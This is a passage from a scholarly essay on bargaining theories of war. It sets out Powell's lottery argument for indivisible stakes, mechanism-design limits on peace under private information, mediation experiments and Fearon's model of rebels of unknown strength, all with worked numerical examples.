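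The province example shows why B's threat to attack works. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise to 0.7 only if it builds a new weapon, which takes a year. If B sees the work begin, it does better by attacking, since war gives it 11.2 and peace at most 9.36. A would then get 4.8 minus whatever it had spent on the weapon. If A doesn't build the weapon, it can get a settlement worth up to 8.8. The shift in power is large enough to make B's threat credible, so A doesn't attempt it.

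Now suppose B cannot see what A is building. They have agreed that B will get 0.6 a year, which is worth 12 to B if A keeps its word. If A is secretly building the weapon, B will get 0.6 this year and then at most 8.8 from next year, worth at most 8.96 today. B does better by attacking if it thinks the chance of a secret programme is above about 26 per cent. B might therefore attack even though A has built nothing and would have kept the settlement. A cannot reassure B just by denying that it has a programme, because it would also deny a real one.

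The strongest argument for the opposite reduction starts from the fact that states largely choose how much military power to build. If a dangerous build-up is visible, the other side can deter it or bargain over it. A war over shifting power therefore requires a build-up that the other side cannot see, so the cause of the war is hidden information. Powell gives this argument some support. He grants that his condition seems to require a very large shift in power, and that this may look suspect because a state that falls behind can offset at least part of the change by moving resources from civilian uses into its armed forces.

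The argument is strong for secret weapons programmes. If B could inspect A's factories, the war in the last example would not happen, even though A still could not make a binding promise. Disclosure would make such a promise unnecessary, as long as B could see the programme in time and was able to attack before A finished it.

But a binding promise would also prevent that war. If A could make itself unable to build the weapon, and B knew this, B would not need to inspect anything. The war occurs only if A can act in secret and also cannot commit, so this case gives no more reason to call commitment problems information problems than to call information problems commitment problems.

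The opposite reduction fails when nobody can stop the shift. In the original example, A's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.7 whatever either side does. Both sides know everything, and B attacks because it knows A will grow stronger, so more information would not prevent the war. Debs and Monteiro note that scholars consider large, rapid shifts in power from economic growth enough to cause preventive war, and they limit their claim about transparency to military investments.

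A defender of the reduction can cite *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, where Monteiro says that growth rarely causes large, rapid shifts in power. Slow growth gives the rising side time to compensate the declining one, as the five-year version of the example shows. But how slow it must be depends on who controls the bargaining. When the rising side made every offer and conceded as little as it could, a five-point change in a single year was already too much.

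Some commitment problems involve no shift in power. Spaniel and colleagues describe stalling wars, such as the one in Sri Lanka, as distinct from wars over hidden arming. They find that a stalling war can be unavoidable even when the two sides can renegotiate as they go. Both sides already know everything relevant, so inspections would reveal nothing new.

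## Indivisible stakes and the lottery argument

Spaniel and colleagues see a close connection between stalling wars and disputes over indivisible stakes. In both cases, there is an arrangement both sides prefer to war, but one side would later fight rather than carry it out. For an indivisible prize, the arrangement is a weighted coin toss, and Powell relies on it to argue that indivisibility should be dropped from Fearon's list of explanations.

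### Powell's argument in steps

Suppose the prize of 100 in the opening example is a city that only one side can hold. As before, A wins a war with probability 0.6, and war destroys a fifth of the prize. Powell's argument then has three premises:

1. War allocates the city by chance and at a cost. A gets it with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the winner's city is worth only 80.
2. The two sides could instead draw lots with the same odds at no cost, and the winner's city would be worth 100.
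3. Each side judges a procedure by its expected payoff.

The draw is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, while war is worth 48 and 32, so both prefer the draw. The bargaining range therefore isn't empty once it includes lotteries as well as fixed divisions. Powell concludes that the obstacle is the loser's incentive to fight after the draw. Accepting the result leaves the loser with nothing, while fighting is worth an expected 48 to A or 32 to B. Each side knows this about the other, so neither expects the draw to settle the dispute.

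Powell's argument holds for any complete-information game, not just this simple form of war. It requires only each side's chance of ending up with the prize and the share of its value lost in the process. If A's victory would ruin 10 per cent of the city and B's would ruin 40 per cent, fighting is worth 54 to A and 24 to B. A costless lottery with the same odds is still worth 60 to A and 40 to B.

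Fearon attributed the failure to arrange such compromises to other obstacles, often in domestic politics. Powell attributes it to the parties' inability to commit. He reaches this conclusion by eliminating other explanations, so his argument is only as strong as the premises he uses to rule them out.

### When a lottery would enforce itself

The loser of the lottery might comply even if nobody could force it to. The standard model implies a condition for this, which is derived below and is not a result in Powell's article.

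Suppose fighting reduces each side's payoff by 20, whoever wins. War is then worth 60 − 20 = 40 to A and 40 − 20 = 20 to B. Before any draw, A would rather fight than let B have the city, because 40 is more than nothing. Now suppose A agrees to a draw and loses. If holding the city doesn't make B any harder to beat, A still wins a war with probability 0.6, so war is still worth 40 to A, and it fights. The same reasoning applies to B. So a side that would fight rather than give up the city before the draw will also fight after losing the draw. If one side would not have fought in the first place, they didn't need a draw, because the other side could have taken the city.

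The loser of the lottery complies only if the winner's possession of the city lowers the loser's chance of winning a war enough. Each side gives up once its chance is 0.2 or lower, so B's possession would have to cut A's chance from 0.6 to 0.2, and A's possession would have to cut B's from 0.4 to 0.2. In general, with the prize worth 1, a side complies when its chance of winning is no greater than its cost of fighting. If war has no fixed cost and only destroys a fraction of the prize, any chance of victory is better than nothing, so the loser complies only if it has no chance at all.

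A fortress might shift the odds that far, but the shift has to come before the loser can react. If A already holds the fortress and loses the draw, it keeps its old odds until it hands the fortress over, so it fights instead. If nobody holds the fortress, each side has a reason to skip the draw and seize it, because whoever occupies it first gets the whole prize for certain. A neutral custodian could hold the fortress and pass it straight to the winner, but both sides would have to rely on the custodian to do so.

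Losers also have a reason to comply if more draws are coming, as they were for Fearon's Mafia bosses, who allocated construction contracts by lottery. Suppose a contract worth 100 comes up every year and A has just lost this year's draw. If A complies, it gets nothing now and can expect 60 in each later year. If it fights, the draws end and it can expect 48 a year, starting this year. A does better by complying if it values next year's income at more than 80 per cent of this year's, and the same threshold applies to B. Patience therefore makes this kind of lottery safer. Spaniel and colleagues also reject the idea, which they trace to the political scientist Monica Toft, that bargaining fails when both sides are patient.

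### Payments and taking turns

A single lottery draw is hard to enforce because it leaves the loser with nothing. An arrangement that always leaves each side with something worth keeping may hold without outside enforcement, even though the city is not divided.

Suppose holding the city brings in 5 a year and each side values next year's income at 95 per cent of this year's, so the income stream is worth 100. A could keep the city and compensate B. A single payment of 40 would be unsafe, because B could take it and then start a war worth another 32 to B. Payments of 2 a year are also worth 40, but B would lose the remaining payments by attacking. A would not gain by stopping the payments, since the arrangement is worth 60 to A and the resulting war would be worth only 48. If holding the city made A much stronger, however, A could later cut the payments, so B would want more in advance. Indivisibility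 is therefore most dangerous when the parties also have little to pay with. Baliga and Sjöström say that war over an indivisible resource may be unavoidable if the parties' ability to make transfers is limited.

The two sides could also take turns. If A held the city for three years out of every five, A's prospects would be worth least, about 57, when B's two years begin, and B's would be worth least, about 37, when A's three years begin. Even then, each side would have more than it could expect from war, so each would hand the city over on time. But if possession raised the holder's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, B would refuse to give the city back. Rotation therefore suits prizes that give their holder little military advantage, unlike a one-off draw, which is self-enforcing only when that advantage is large.

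Governments have used several arrangements of this kind. Young (1994), in *Dividing the Indivisible*, describes how the four powers that occupied Vienna after the Second World War each ran a sector and jointly governed the centre through a council with a rotating chair. The countries that claim parts of Antarctica agreed in a 1959 treaty to reserve it for scientific work instead of pressing their claims. Negotiators on the law of the sea adapted the rule by which one child cuts a cake and the other chooses. A company that wanted to mine the seabed had to develop two sites and let an international enterprise, acting for developing countries, pick one. However, Young knows of no case in which two countries sold disputed land to a third and shared the money.

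Young also observes that when people call something indivisible, they usually mean that dividing it would destroy much of its value. Both sides can still prefer a split to war, as long as the split wastes less than war would. If partition would destroy 15 of the city's 100, for example, A could take 51 and B 34, and each would do better than in war.

### Sacred places and constructed indivisibility

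Three political scientists, Ron Hassner, Stacie Goddard and Monica Toft, have argued that indivisibility matters much more than Fearon thought.

In *War on Sacred Grounds*, Hassner (2025) studies contested sacred sites, including Jerusalem and the site at Ayodhya in India that Hindus and Muslims both claim. In summaries of his work titled *holy places*, he says that sacred sites, unlike other land, are indivisible because of how believers experience the sacred. He thinks believers of different faiths can share only small folk sites on the margins of religious life, where coexistence "matters the least."

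Goddard argues that indivisibility arises from the bargaining itself. Leaders justify their claims to territory in ways that bring them political advantage, and some justifications leave them unable to accept that the other side also has a legitimate claim. She calls indivisible territory "a social construct" and a contingent outcome in a passage reprinted in Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009). Toft attributes ethnic violence to the belief that a homeland is an indivisible part of a group's identity. She adds, in a passage quoted in Sosis's *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, that constructed indivisibility works the same way as natural indivisibility unless people can easily undo the construction.

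Powell replies to all three that indivisibility still doesn't explain war, though he considers how hard states bargain over particular issues an interesting question. His argument doesn't depend on where the indivisibility comes from. A lottery gives the whole shrine to one side, so nobody has to share or divide it. Baliga and Sjöström summarise Hassner's view of sacred spaces as being that each side will accept nothing short of complete victory. Even then, a lottery offers A the same 60 per cent chance of complete victory as war does, and the shrine survives undamaged.

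The factual claim that believers will never divide holy places is also open to doubt. Sosis, an anthropologist, accepts that shrines and sacred objects are generally indivisible but thinks sacred land is different, because people's idea of the land often bears little resemblance to the physical territory. He notes that Israeli governments from 1972 declared Gaza eternally united with Israel, yet Israel handed over its governance in 1993 and removed its settlers in 2005. Even shrines may allow arrangements other than full control by one side. *Governing the Sacred* (Perez 2024) compares five models for governing disputed sites such as the Temple Mount and the Church of the Holy Sepulchre.

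### Parties that reject the draw

The beliefs that prevent a division may also rule out a lottery. A government that lost a shrine in battle could say it had done its duty, but one that lost it in a coin toss would have agreed to gamble with something holy. Such a government cares about the procedure as well as the outcome, which conflicts with Powell's third premise. Baliga and Sjöström add in a footnote to their account of his argument that pride and ideology can rule out a coin toss. Eswaran (2021) argues more broadly that conflict may be inevitable if two parties treat the same land as sacred and reason from duty instead of weighing payoffs.

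Suppose that agreeing to a lottery would disgrace the leaders on each side, and that each side counts this as a loss of 15. The lottery is now worth 45 to A and 25 to B, and both prefer war. Changing the odds would not help, because A would want at least a 63 per cent chance of winning and B at least 47 per cent, which add up to more than 100. No lottery can satisfy both sides once their combined loss from agreeing to it is greater than what war would destroy. Here the combined loss is 30, and war would destroy 20. A court that could enforce the result would make no difference, because neither side would enter the lottery.

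People seem to dislike lotteries even where the law would hold them to the result. Young considers two heirs who have inherited one painting and could lose much of its value in legal fees. They could toss a coin, but he says this is quite uncommon in practice and blames the envy and regret that follow. Inability to commit is a poor explanation here, since heirs can sign enforceable agreements. But they can usually sell the painting or compensate each other, so they may avoid the coin toss only because they have better options. Young finds that lotteries are also rare among governments, though India and Pakistan tossed a coin for some common property at partition in 1947. This rarity is equally consistent with Young's explanation and with Powell's, that governments cannot commit to accepting the result.

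Powell's lottery could also seem unjust. Young thinks indivisible goods cause conflict because they frustrate the parties' desire for justice. He points out that choosing a lottery does not determine what chance each claimant should get. Claimants might want equal chances, or chances proportional to need or desert. Powell's draw gives A a 60 per cent chance because A would probably win a war. A side that believes it has a right to the city may refuse to let military strength set the odds.

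Payment can offend in the same way. Heirs often sell a painting and divide the money, as Young notes, but divorcing parents do not sell a child. They share custody, or a court gives the child to the fitter parent. Apologies and other symbolic concessions may succeed where money fails. Sosis cites research by Ginges and colleagues which found that such concessions carry significant weight with parties in conflict, even though they have little economic value.

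If no lottery, payment or rotation is acceptable to both sides, there is no settlement that both prefer to war. Baliga and Sjöström call such a war Pareto optimal, because no alternative would make one side better off without making the other worse off, and they leave these wars out of their survey. Powell can exclude them too, because he set out to explain why parties miss a settlement that both would prefer. This preserves his claim about the inefficiency puzzle, but it implies that some wars between parties acting consistently on their own values result from neither informational problems nor commitment problems.

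### Disagreement about the odds

The lottery also has to use odds that both sides accept, which Powell secures by assuming complete information.

Suppose instead that A thinks it would win with probability 0.8, while B puts its own chance at 0.5. War then seems worth 64 to A and 40 to B, so A will not accept less than a 64 per cent chance in the draw, nor B less than 40 per cent. These add up to 104, so no lottery satisfies both, even if a court would enforce the result. If A put its chance at only 0.7, any draw that gave A between 56 and 60 per cent would suit both. When war destroys a fifth of the prize, the lottery fails only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1.25.

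The lottery argument does not require complete information. If both sides agree on the odds and only the costs of fighting are private, each side prefers a lottery at those odds to war, whatever its costs, because it avoids them. Serious disagreement about who would win does defeat the lottery, but it would also defeat a fixed division of the city, even if the city could be divided. The obstacle in that case is each side's private information about its own strength, and indivisibility adds nothing to it.

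### Parties that like risk

Powell extends the lottery argument to risk-acceptant parties, who prefer a gamble to a sure payment equal to its average value, and he credits Fearon with pointing out the extension. Suppose the prize is divisible again, and A would not give up a 0.6 chance of 80 for less than a sure 75, which is more than the 68 that B will concede. A would still exchange a 0.6 chance of 80 for a 0.6 chance of 100, however strong its taste for risk, because the odds are the same and the prize is larger. B also gains, because it gets a 0.4 chance of 100 instead of 80.

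Compliance is again the difficulty. After losing the draw, A would still rather go to war than accept less than 75. If the draw does not change the odds of war, it is self-enforcing only if every possible result gives each side at least what it would demand for staying at peace, which is 75 for A and 32 for B. These demands total 107 and the prize is 100, so no fixed split can meet both, and neither can a lottery over splits.

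The extension covers states that like gambling, but not those that "enjoy the activity of fighting for its own sake, as a consumption good," which Fearon excludes. Such a state has no reason to prefer a costless draw to a war with the same odds, because the draw would deprive it of the fighting.

### The sense in which indivisibility reduces

Powell shows that indivisible stakes will not lead the parties to war if they agree on the odds, care only about outcomes, and can bind themselves to the result of a lottery before the draw.

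But making the prize divisible would also prevent the war. Baliga and Sjöström point out that when neither side gains by striking first, a split in proportion to military strength needs no treaty, because each side prefers its share to war. A and B could divide 100 into 60 and 40 and keep the peace without a court. If they can neither divide the prize nor take turns with it nor compensate each other, they need a court to hold the loser of a 60–40 lottery to the result. Indivisibility makes enforcement necessary here, so it remains part of the cause of the war even though a binding agreement would prevent the war.

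The argument does not show that wars over indivisible stakes share a mechanism with preventive wars. In a preventive war, one side attacks because it will be weaker if it waits. A side that has just lost the lottery is as strong as before, and it fights because it would now get nothing from peace. This is closer to a stalling war, in which the impatient side would rather fight than hand over land on the agreed date.

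## Private information when agreements are binding

A court that could enforce the result of a lottery could also avert preventive wars and stalling wars. If private information were just another commitment problem, A and B would never fight if they had such a court.

Whether binding agreements prevent war depends on whether the parties sign before they know their own strength (ex ante commitment) or after (interim commitment). Interim commitment is usually the more realistic assumption, since governments and firms tend to enter negotiations knowing things about themselves that the other side does not.

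### The risk in a single offer

In the opening example, B could safely offer A 72, or offer 48 and gamble that A was weak. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay discuss a version of this gamble from a model by Reed, in which strength varies continuously. One side makes an offer, and only the other side knows who would probably win.

Suppose A demands a share of a prize worth 100. B knows A's exact chance of winning a war, while A knows only that it lies between 0.4 and 0.8, with every value equally likely. War costs each side 15. B's chance of winning is at most 0.6, so it expects at most 45 from war and will always accept a demand of 55.

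A can do better by asking for slightly more than the safe demand of 55. A demand of 56 gains A one point if B accepts, but adds a 2.5 per cent risk that B will fight. If the extra point causes a war, A loses about 30 points. That is everything the two sides waste by fighting, and it all falls on A because B was almost indifferent between accepting and fighting. The expected loss is therefore 0.75 points, which is less than the gain. As the demand rises, each extra point is worth less to A because B is less likely to accept. The gain and the loss balance at a demand of 65, where A runs a 25 per cent risk of war and expects 56.25 points overall, compared with 55 from the safe demand.

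As in the opening example, a court would not stop this gamble, but a different procedure would. If a third party proposed an equal split and A could not ask for more, both sides would accept, because A expects 45 from war and even the strongest B expects no more than 45. Fey and Ramsay give the general condition for this case. A will make a safe demand only if the two sides' combined costs of war are at least as large as the range of A's possible chances of winning. Some procedure can guarantee peace if the combined costs are at least half that range. In this example the range is 40 points and the combined costs are 30, so the war happens because A sets the terms.

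Longer negotiations would not necessarily help. Fey and Kenkel (2019) prove in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?* that when only one side has private information, any equilibrium outcome of a longer negotiation could also have come from some take-it-or-leave-it offer. All the types that settle must get the same terms, because a type getting worse terms would imitate one getting better terms. Types too strong to accept those terms fight. The equal split fits this pattern because it has the same result as a demand for 50 by A. It keeps the peace only because A is not free to demand 65. The proof does not cover surprise attacks or procedures with chance events, such as a random breakdown of talks.

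### What no procedure can achieve

To show that war is unavoidable, one has to rule out every procedure the parties might use, including ones nobody has thought of. Economists do this with mechanism design, which relies on the revelation principle, a result Roger Myerson published in 1979.

Any procedure that rational parties would use can be replaced by an umpire who privately asks each party for its type and then makes the moves that this type would have made. If a weak party could gain by telling the umpire it was strong, it could also have gained in the original procedure by acting as a strong party does. Since the parties were already playing as well as they could, neither has a reason to lie to the umpire, and the outcome is the same as before. So if no umpire can both guarantee peace and give the parties a reason to be honest, no procedure can guarantee peace.

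Suppose A and B are each strong or weak with equal chance, and each knows only its own type. Two sides of the same type are equally likely to win a war, and a strong side beats a weak one with probability 0.9. War reduces the prize from 100 to 80.

| Value of war to | Against a weak side | Against a strong side | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong side | 72 | 40 | 56 |
| A weak side | 40 | 8 | 24 |

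Now imagine a procedure that never ends in war:

1. Each side's payoff is simply its share of the prize, which is worth as much to a weak side as to a strong one.
2. A weak side can act as if it were strong, and a strong side as if it were weak. Both types must therefore expect the same share, or one would imitate the other.
3. A strong side can refuse to take part and expect 56 from war, so the procedure must give it at least 56 on average. By the previous step, a weak side must expect at least 56 too.
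4. The same is true of the other side. Together they must expect at least 112, but there is only 100 to divide.

No such procedure exists, even though a court would enforce any agreement the two sides signed. Lotteries, mediators and payments between A and B do not help, because none of them adds anything to the 100. A third party could prevent the war by contributing 12, which would be enough to give each side 56.

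Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, analyse this model for any set of numbers. Let the prize be worth 1, let war leave a fraction θ of it, let *q* be the chance that a side is strong, and let *p* be the chance that a strong side beats a weak one. An equal split keeps the peace if

(1 − *q*)*p*θ + *q*θ/2 ≤ 1/2.

The left-hand side is what a strong side expects from war. If war left only 70 in the example, a strong side would expect 49, and both types would accept an equal split. Peace is possible there if war destroys at least about 29 per cent of the prize. Private information therefore makes war unavoidable only when war would destroy a small enough share of the prize.

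Even when no procedure can guarantee peace, some lead to war less often than others. Hörner and colleagues, following a 2006 paper by the economists Helmut Bester and Karl Wärneryd, work out how an arbitrator could make war least likely. The arbitrator hears each side in private and issues binding decisions, but each side decides whether to take part after learning whether it is strong or weak. If war leaves 80, their formulas give this plan. Two weak sides split the prize equally. A strong side and a weak one settle at 72 to 28 five times in six and otherwise fight. Two sides that claim to be strong always fight.

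War breaks out in a third of cases under this plan. An arbitrator who stepped in to stop those wars would give weak sides a reason to lie. A weak side already expects about 37.3 whether it tells the truth or claims to be strong, so any further concession to sides that claim strength would make lying the better choice. In practice an arbitrator might decline to rule and leave the two sides to fight, but would not order a war.

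### Signing early

A and B can avoid this war if they sign a binding agreement to split equally before they learn their types. At that point each expects 40 from war, so both gain from the agreement. As with the treaty signed before A's weapons test, the court has to enforce the agreement against a side that later learns it is strong.

An early treaty of this kind works whenever the two sides begin with the same beliefs. If they agree on what each would get from war on average, the two amounts add up to less than the prize, because war destroys something. A fixed split can then give each side more than it expects from fighting.

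It can even be enough for only one side to sign before learning its type. Suppose A already knows its type, while B knows neither A's type nor its own. A strong A wants at least 56 and B wants at least 40, so B and both types of A would accept any split that gives A between 56 and 60. B learns nothing about A's type from A's acceptance, because both types accept.

The full unification relies on treaties like these, signed before the two sides learn their types. After they learn them, the court can enforce agreements just as well, but it can no longer guarantee peace, because each side knows something the other does not.

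### Showing strength

Verifiable disclosure also prevents the war, even after the parties have learned their types. Once both types are known, every pairing has a bargaining range. Two sides of the same type expect 40 each from war and can split the prize equally. When a strong side faces a weak one, the strong side expects 72 from war and the weak side expects 8. They could share the 20 that peace saves equally and settle at 82 to 18.

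A strong side would want to prove its strength, because it could then expect 66 on average instead of 56. A weak side might prefer to hide its weakness, since it would expect 34 after disclosure and 37.3 under the best arbitrator. But silence would not help, because the other side would infer that it was weak, knowing that a strong side would have come forward. The argument requires proof that a weak side cannot fake, such as an inspection or, for some software agents, a look at their code.

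Like other splits that both sides prefer to war, these settlements need no outside enforcement if neither side gains by striking first and no shift in power is coming. Disclosure alone can therefore prevent this war, but binding agreements signed at the same late stage cannot prevent it on their own. By the removal test, the war is at least as clearly an information problem as a commitment problem.

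### Hidden costs and hidden strength

Private information does not always make war unavoidable, even when war would do the parties little harm. Fey and Ramsay show that it matters whether the parties are hiding how much war would hurt them or how strong they are. In the 1930s, British officials knew fairly well how strong Germany was but not how far Hitler would go. In 1973, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself but did not know how well its army would handle a surprise attack on two fronts.

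If both sides know that A would win with probability 0.6, and only their costs of fighting are private, a 60–40 split always keeps the peace, because war is worth at most 60 to A and 40 to B. Fey and Ramsay prove that if costs could be as low as zero, any procedure that always avoids war must give each side these same average shares, whatever its costs. A procedure can therefore give a side more for having lower costs only if it sometimes ends in war. Hidden costs can still cause wars when one side is free to press for better terms, even though a peaceful procedure always exists.

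When strength is private information, they find a threshold for the combined cost of war. It depends on the chance that each side's strongest type would win, averaged over the opponents it might face. If the two chances add up to more than 1, the excess is the smallest combined cost at which any procedure can guarantee peace. In the constructed example, a strong side wins with probability 0.7 on average, so the total is 1.4 and the excess is 0.4. If war imposed fixed costs, they would have to total at least 40. The earlier figure of 29 is lower because it applies when war destroys part of the prize, in which case a side that expects to win bears most of the loss.

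Fey and Ramsay assume that the two sides' types are independent and that either side can reject any settlement and fight, so agreements in their model are not binding. But their impossibility proof relies only on the average share each type expects. It therefore also applies to parties that can refuse to enter a procedure but must accept its result once they enter.

The proof builds on a 1983 result about trade by Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. A buyer and a seller each privately know what an item is worth to them. Contracts are binding, but either party can decline to take part. If they are unsure whether the buyer values the item more than the seller does, no procedure can guarantee that they trade exactly when both would gain, unless an outsider contributes money. Private information can therefore prevent a deal that would benefit both parties, even when courts reliably enforce contracts.

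In that model of trade, the problem disappears if both parties know that a deal would benefit them. The same is true of war when only costs are private, but not when strength is private, because A's strength also reduces what B can expect from fighting. In the example, both sides know that any war would waste 20. Yet if both are strong, each expects to do well because its opponent may be weak, and no division of 100 can give both as much as they expect from fighting.

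### A mediator without a court

A court may be unable to guarantee peace once the parties know their types. Hörner and colleagues find that, in their model, an arbitrator whose decisions are binding prevents no more wars than a mediator who can only make suggestions.

In the constructed example, direct talks do as well as the arbitrator if the two sides can use a public lottery to decide when talks break down. The arbitrator's settlement of 72 to 28 gives the strong side as much as it could get by fighting a weak opponent, so the settlement doesn't need enforcing.

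Enforcement appears to matter more if war reduces the prize to 70 and a strong side always beats a weak one. A strong side then expects 70 from fighting a weak side and 35 from fighting another strong one. When a strong side faces a weak one, an arbitrator would give the strong side 62.5 and the weak side 37.5. Two strong sides would split the prize equally half the time and otherwise fight, so war would break out in one case in eight overall. A mediator cannot simply suggest 62.5, because a strong side that learned it faced a weak one would fight for 70.

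The mediator can get the same average result by concealing the opponent's type. When a strong side meets a weak one, the mediator suggests a 70–30 split five times in eight and an equal split three times in eight, which gives the strong side 62.5 on average. A strong side that hears "equal split" cannot tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. The chance that the opponent is weak is three in seven, so war is worth 3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 35 = 50, the same as the equal split, and the strong side has no reason to refuse.

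To conceal information, the mediator must meet each side separately and keep what it hears confidential. In direct talks, each side learns what the other claims to be, and the highest achievable chance of peace falls from 87.5 to 80 per cent.

These results weaken the case for calling such wars commitment problems, since adding a court where there is already a good mediator would not prevent any of them. But the model still relies on some commitment, because the mediator must be able to walk away when both sides claim to be strong, even if a settlement might be possible. If everyone knew that the mediator would keep trying, weak sides would have less reason to admit weakness. Hörner and colleagues find that a mediator who cannot commit to quitting does no better than direct talks. An arbitrator with the same limitation does worse, because the sides would not agree to take part.

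The equivalence between mediators and arbitrators may not extend far beyond this model, which has two equally matched sides with two types each. Hörner and colleagues do not claim that it holds in general, and they acknowledge that the best mechanisms in economics usually require enforcement.

### A laboratory test

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested the mediator with 144 participants, mostly Columbia and Barnard undergraduates, in twelve sessions of twelve. Each pair of players had 100 points to divide, but conflict reduced the total to 70, and a strong player always beat a weak one. The chance of being strong was one half in some sessions and one third in others.

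Each player could claim to be strong, claim to be weak, or stay silent. In one treatment, players sent these messages to each other and then made demands. In a second, they sent the messages to a computer that followed the best mediation plan, which the researchers displayed on a screen throughout. In a third, another participant acted as mediator and earned the most when both players accepted the mediator's suggestion. New pairs formed every round.

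| Result | Half of players strong | A third of players strong |
|---|---|---|
| Peace predicted with the best mediator | 87.5% | 77.8% |
| Peace after direct talks | 57% | 49% |
| Peace with the computer mediator | 55% | 46% |
| Peace with a human mediator | 50% | 40% |
| Weak players who admitted it in direct talks | 31% | 30% |
| Weak players who admitted it to the computer | 57% | 64% |

Confidentiality made weak players about twice as honest, as the theory predicts, but it did not produce more peace. When half the players were strong, excess conflict had two main causes. Many weak players still claimed to be strong, which made the computer quit more often, and strong players who had reported their type honestly rejected more than a third of the equal splits the computer suggested.

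Those rejections were reasonable. If everyone is honest, a strong player is indifferent between accepting an equal split and fighting. If even a few weak players claim to be strong, a strong player offered an equal split is more likely to be facing a weak opponent, and so does better by fighting. Casella and colleagues prove that after any departure from complete honesty, a strong player does best by always refusing equal splits. The participants accepted them more often than this implies.

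Concealment cannot be the whole explanation, though. When only a third of the players were strong, the best plan did not conceal anyone's type, and the computer still did no better than direct talks. Casella and colleagues point out that the same plan allows several equilibria, some with much more conflict than others. They also find that players' mistakes usually reduced their own payoffs very little but made conflict much more common.

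The experiment did not include an arbitrator who could enforce a settlement. Such an arbitrator could have held strong players to the equal splits they refused, although some of those players might then have declined to take part. Enforcement may therefore be more useful in practice than the theory suggests, because the mediator does as well as the arbitrator only if everyone tells the truth.

### When the parties choose their strength

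In the examples so far, chance decides who is strong. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2016), in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, instead let each side choose in secret whether to arm. They find that talks can make war less likely between sides of a given strength but still lead to more war overall, because the talks can encourage both sides to arm.

In the earlier constructed example, war leaves 80. Suppose that a side can become strong by spending 16 on weapons. Without talks, each side states a demand, and they fight if the demands total more than 100. In the best equilibrium, each side arms with probability 0.6 and they fight only if both are armed, so the risk of war is 36 per cent. Each side can expect 36.8 after paying for any weapons.

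If the two sides armed just as often but could talk first, some armed pairs would settle and the risk of war would fall to about 31 per cent. But talking would also raise the advantage of being armed to about 16.8, more than the cost of 16, so each side would arm more often. Arming wouldn't stabilise at a higher level, because once the chance of facing an armed opponent passed about 69 per cent, everyone would accept an equal split and weapons would bring no advantage.

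Meirowitz and colleagues conclude that there is no equilibrium in which the talks work as well as they could. An equilibrium remains in which both sides arm and then fight. The researchers present this as a possibility, since the parties could also ignore the talks and behave as they did before.

A confidential mediator avoids this problem, because the plan that gives a weak side the least reason to claim to be strong also gives it the least reason to arm. In the example, the best mediator would reduce the chance that a side arms to about 55 per cent and the risk of war to about 27 per cent. But this advantage depends on concealing the opponent's type, and Casella and colleagues urge caution because concealment worked badly in their experiment.

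Disclosure has a different drawback here, since it gives both sides a reason to arm. If both could prove their strength after arming, they would never fight. But a side that armed would gain at least 22 from the settlement, whether or not its opponent had armed, so both would arm at a cost of 16 each. They would then split the prize equally and keep 34 each, less than the 36.8 they expected without talks. Both would do better by signing a binding equal split before either armed. If the court enforced it regardless of what each side later built, neither would have a reason to arm, and both would keep 50.

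## How inability to commit keeps information hidden

An early treaty works only if the parties sign it before either has private information. A better argument for treating private information as a commitment problem doesn't need that condition. In this argument, each side already knows its own strength but doesn't reveal it, possibly because the other side cannot promise not to exploit the information.

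Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, suggests that an inability to commit made the 2003 Iraq war harder to avoid. To convince the United States that he was not developing nuclear weapons, Saddam Hussein would have had to give inspectors very wide access. Fearon believes Saddam expected the United States to use that access to undermine his regime, for example by showing his enemies at home that he had no weapons of mass destruction. The United States could not commit to refrain from doing this.

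Accepting an offer can also reveal weakness, which the other side then uses to worsen the terms. Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, quote Pericles' warning to the Athenians that if they gave in, they would "immediately be confronted with some greater demand". Economists call this the ratchet effect and first studied it in contracts and rentals. A customer who agrees to a high rent shows that he values the property, so the owner has no reason to lower the rent later. Customers therefore hold out, and the owner does best to offer everyone a low rent at once. In that setting, the owner's inability to commit leads to quick agreement. Fearon shows that inability to commit can lead to a long war when one side can fight to find out how strong the other is.

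### A government facing rebels of unknown strength

In Fearon's model, a government offers a rebel group part of its revenue each year. If the rebels refuse, the two sides fight for a year. A strong group always survives the fighting, but a weak one may collapse, and the government then keeps all later revenue. Only the rebels know whether they are strong or weak. The government can commit to an offer for only one year.

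Suppose revenue is 3 a year and each side gets 1 in a year of fighting, so fighting wastes 1 a year. A weak group has a 0.5 chance of surviving each year of fighting. Both sides value next year's income at 0.9 times this year's, which makes a permanent income of 1 a year worth 10 if it starts now and 9 if it starts next year.

Fearon assumes that once the government knows the rebels' type, it offers them only as much as they could get by fighting on. A strong group then receives 1 a year, while a weak group receives only about 0.18 because it would probably not survive for long.

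The government wants to make an offer, *x*, that a weak group would accept and a strong group would refuse. It could then settle cheaply with a weak group and pay 1 a year only to a strong one.

| Rebels' choice | Worth to a weak group | Worth to a strong group |
|---|---|---|
| Accept *x* for one year, after which the government treats them as weak | *x* + 1.64 | *x* + 9 |
| Refuse, fight for a year, then receive 1 a year if they survive | 5.5 | 10 |
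| Accept a binding promise of *x* every year | 10*x* | 10*x* |

Without a binding promise, a weak group compares the first two rows. If it refuses, it gets 1 this year and has an even chance of surviving to receive terms worth 9, for an expected total of 5.5. It will therefore reveal itself only for an offer of at least 3.86, more than the government's entire revenue.

Even if the government could borrow enough to pay 3.86, a strong group would accept the money too. It could accept for a year, reject the poor terms that followed, and go back to fighting, which would still give it 1 a year. A strong group therefore refuses the first offer only if that offer is at most 1. Since no offer is both at least 3.86 and at most 1, the government cannot use offers to tell the two types apart.

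Fearon shows that the same thing happens whenever the discount factor is above 1/(1 + β), where β is a weak group's chance of surviving a year. In the example, the threshold is two-thirds. Patience makes the problem worse because a more patient weak group cares more about the terms it will face after revealing that it is weak.

### Fighting to find out

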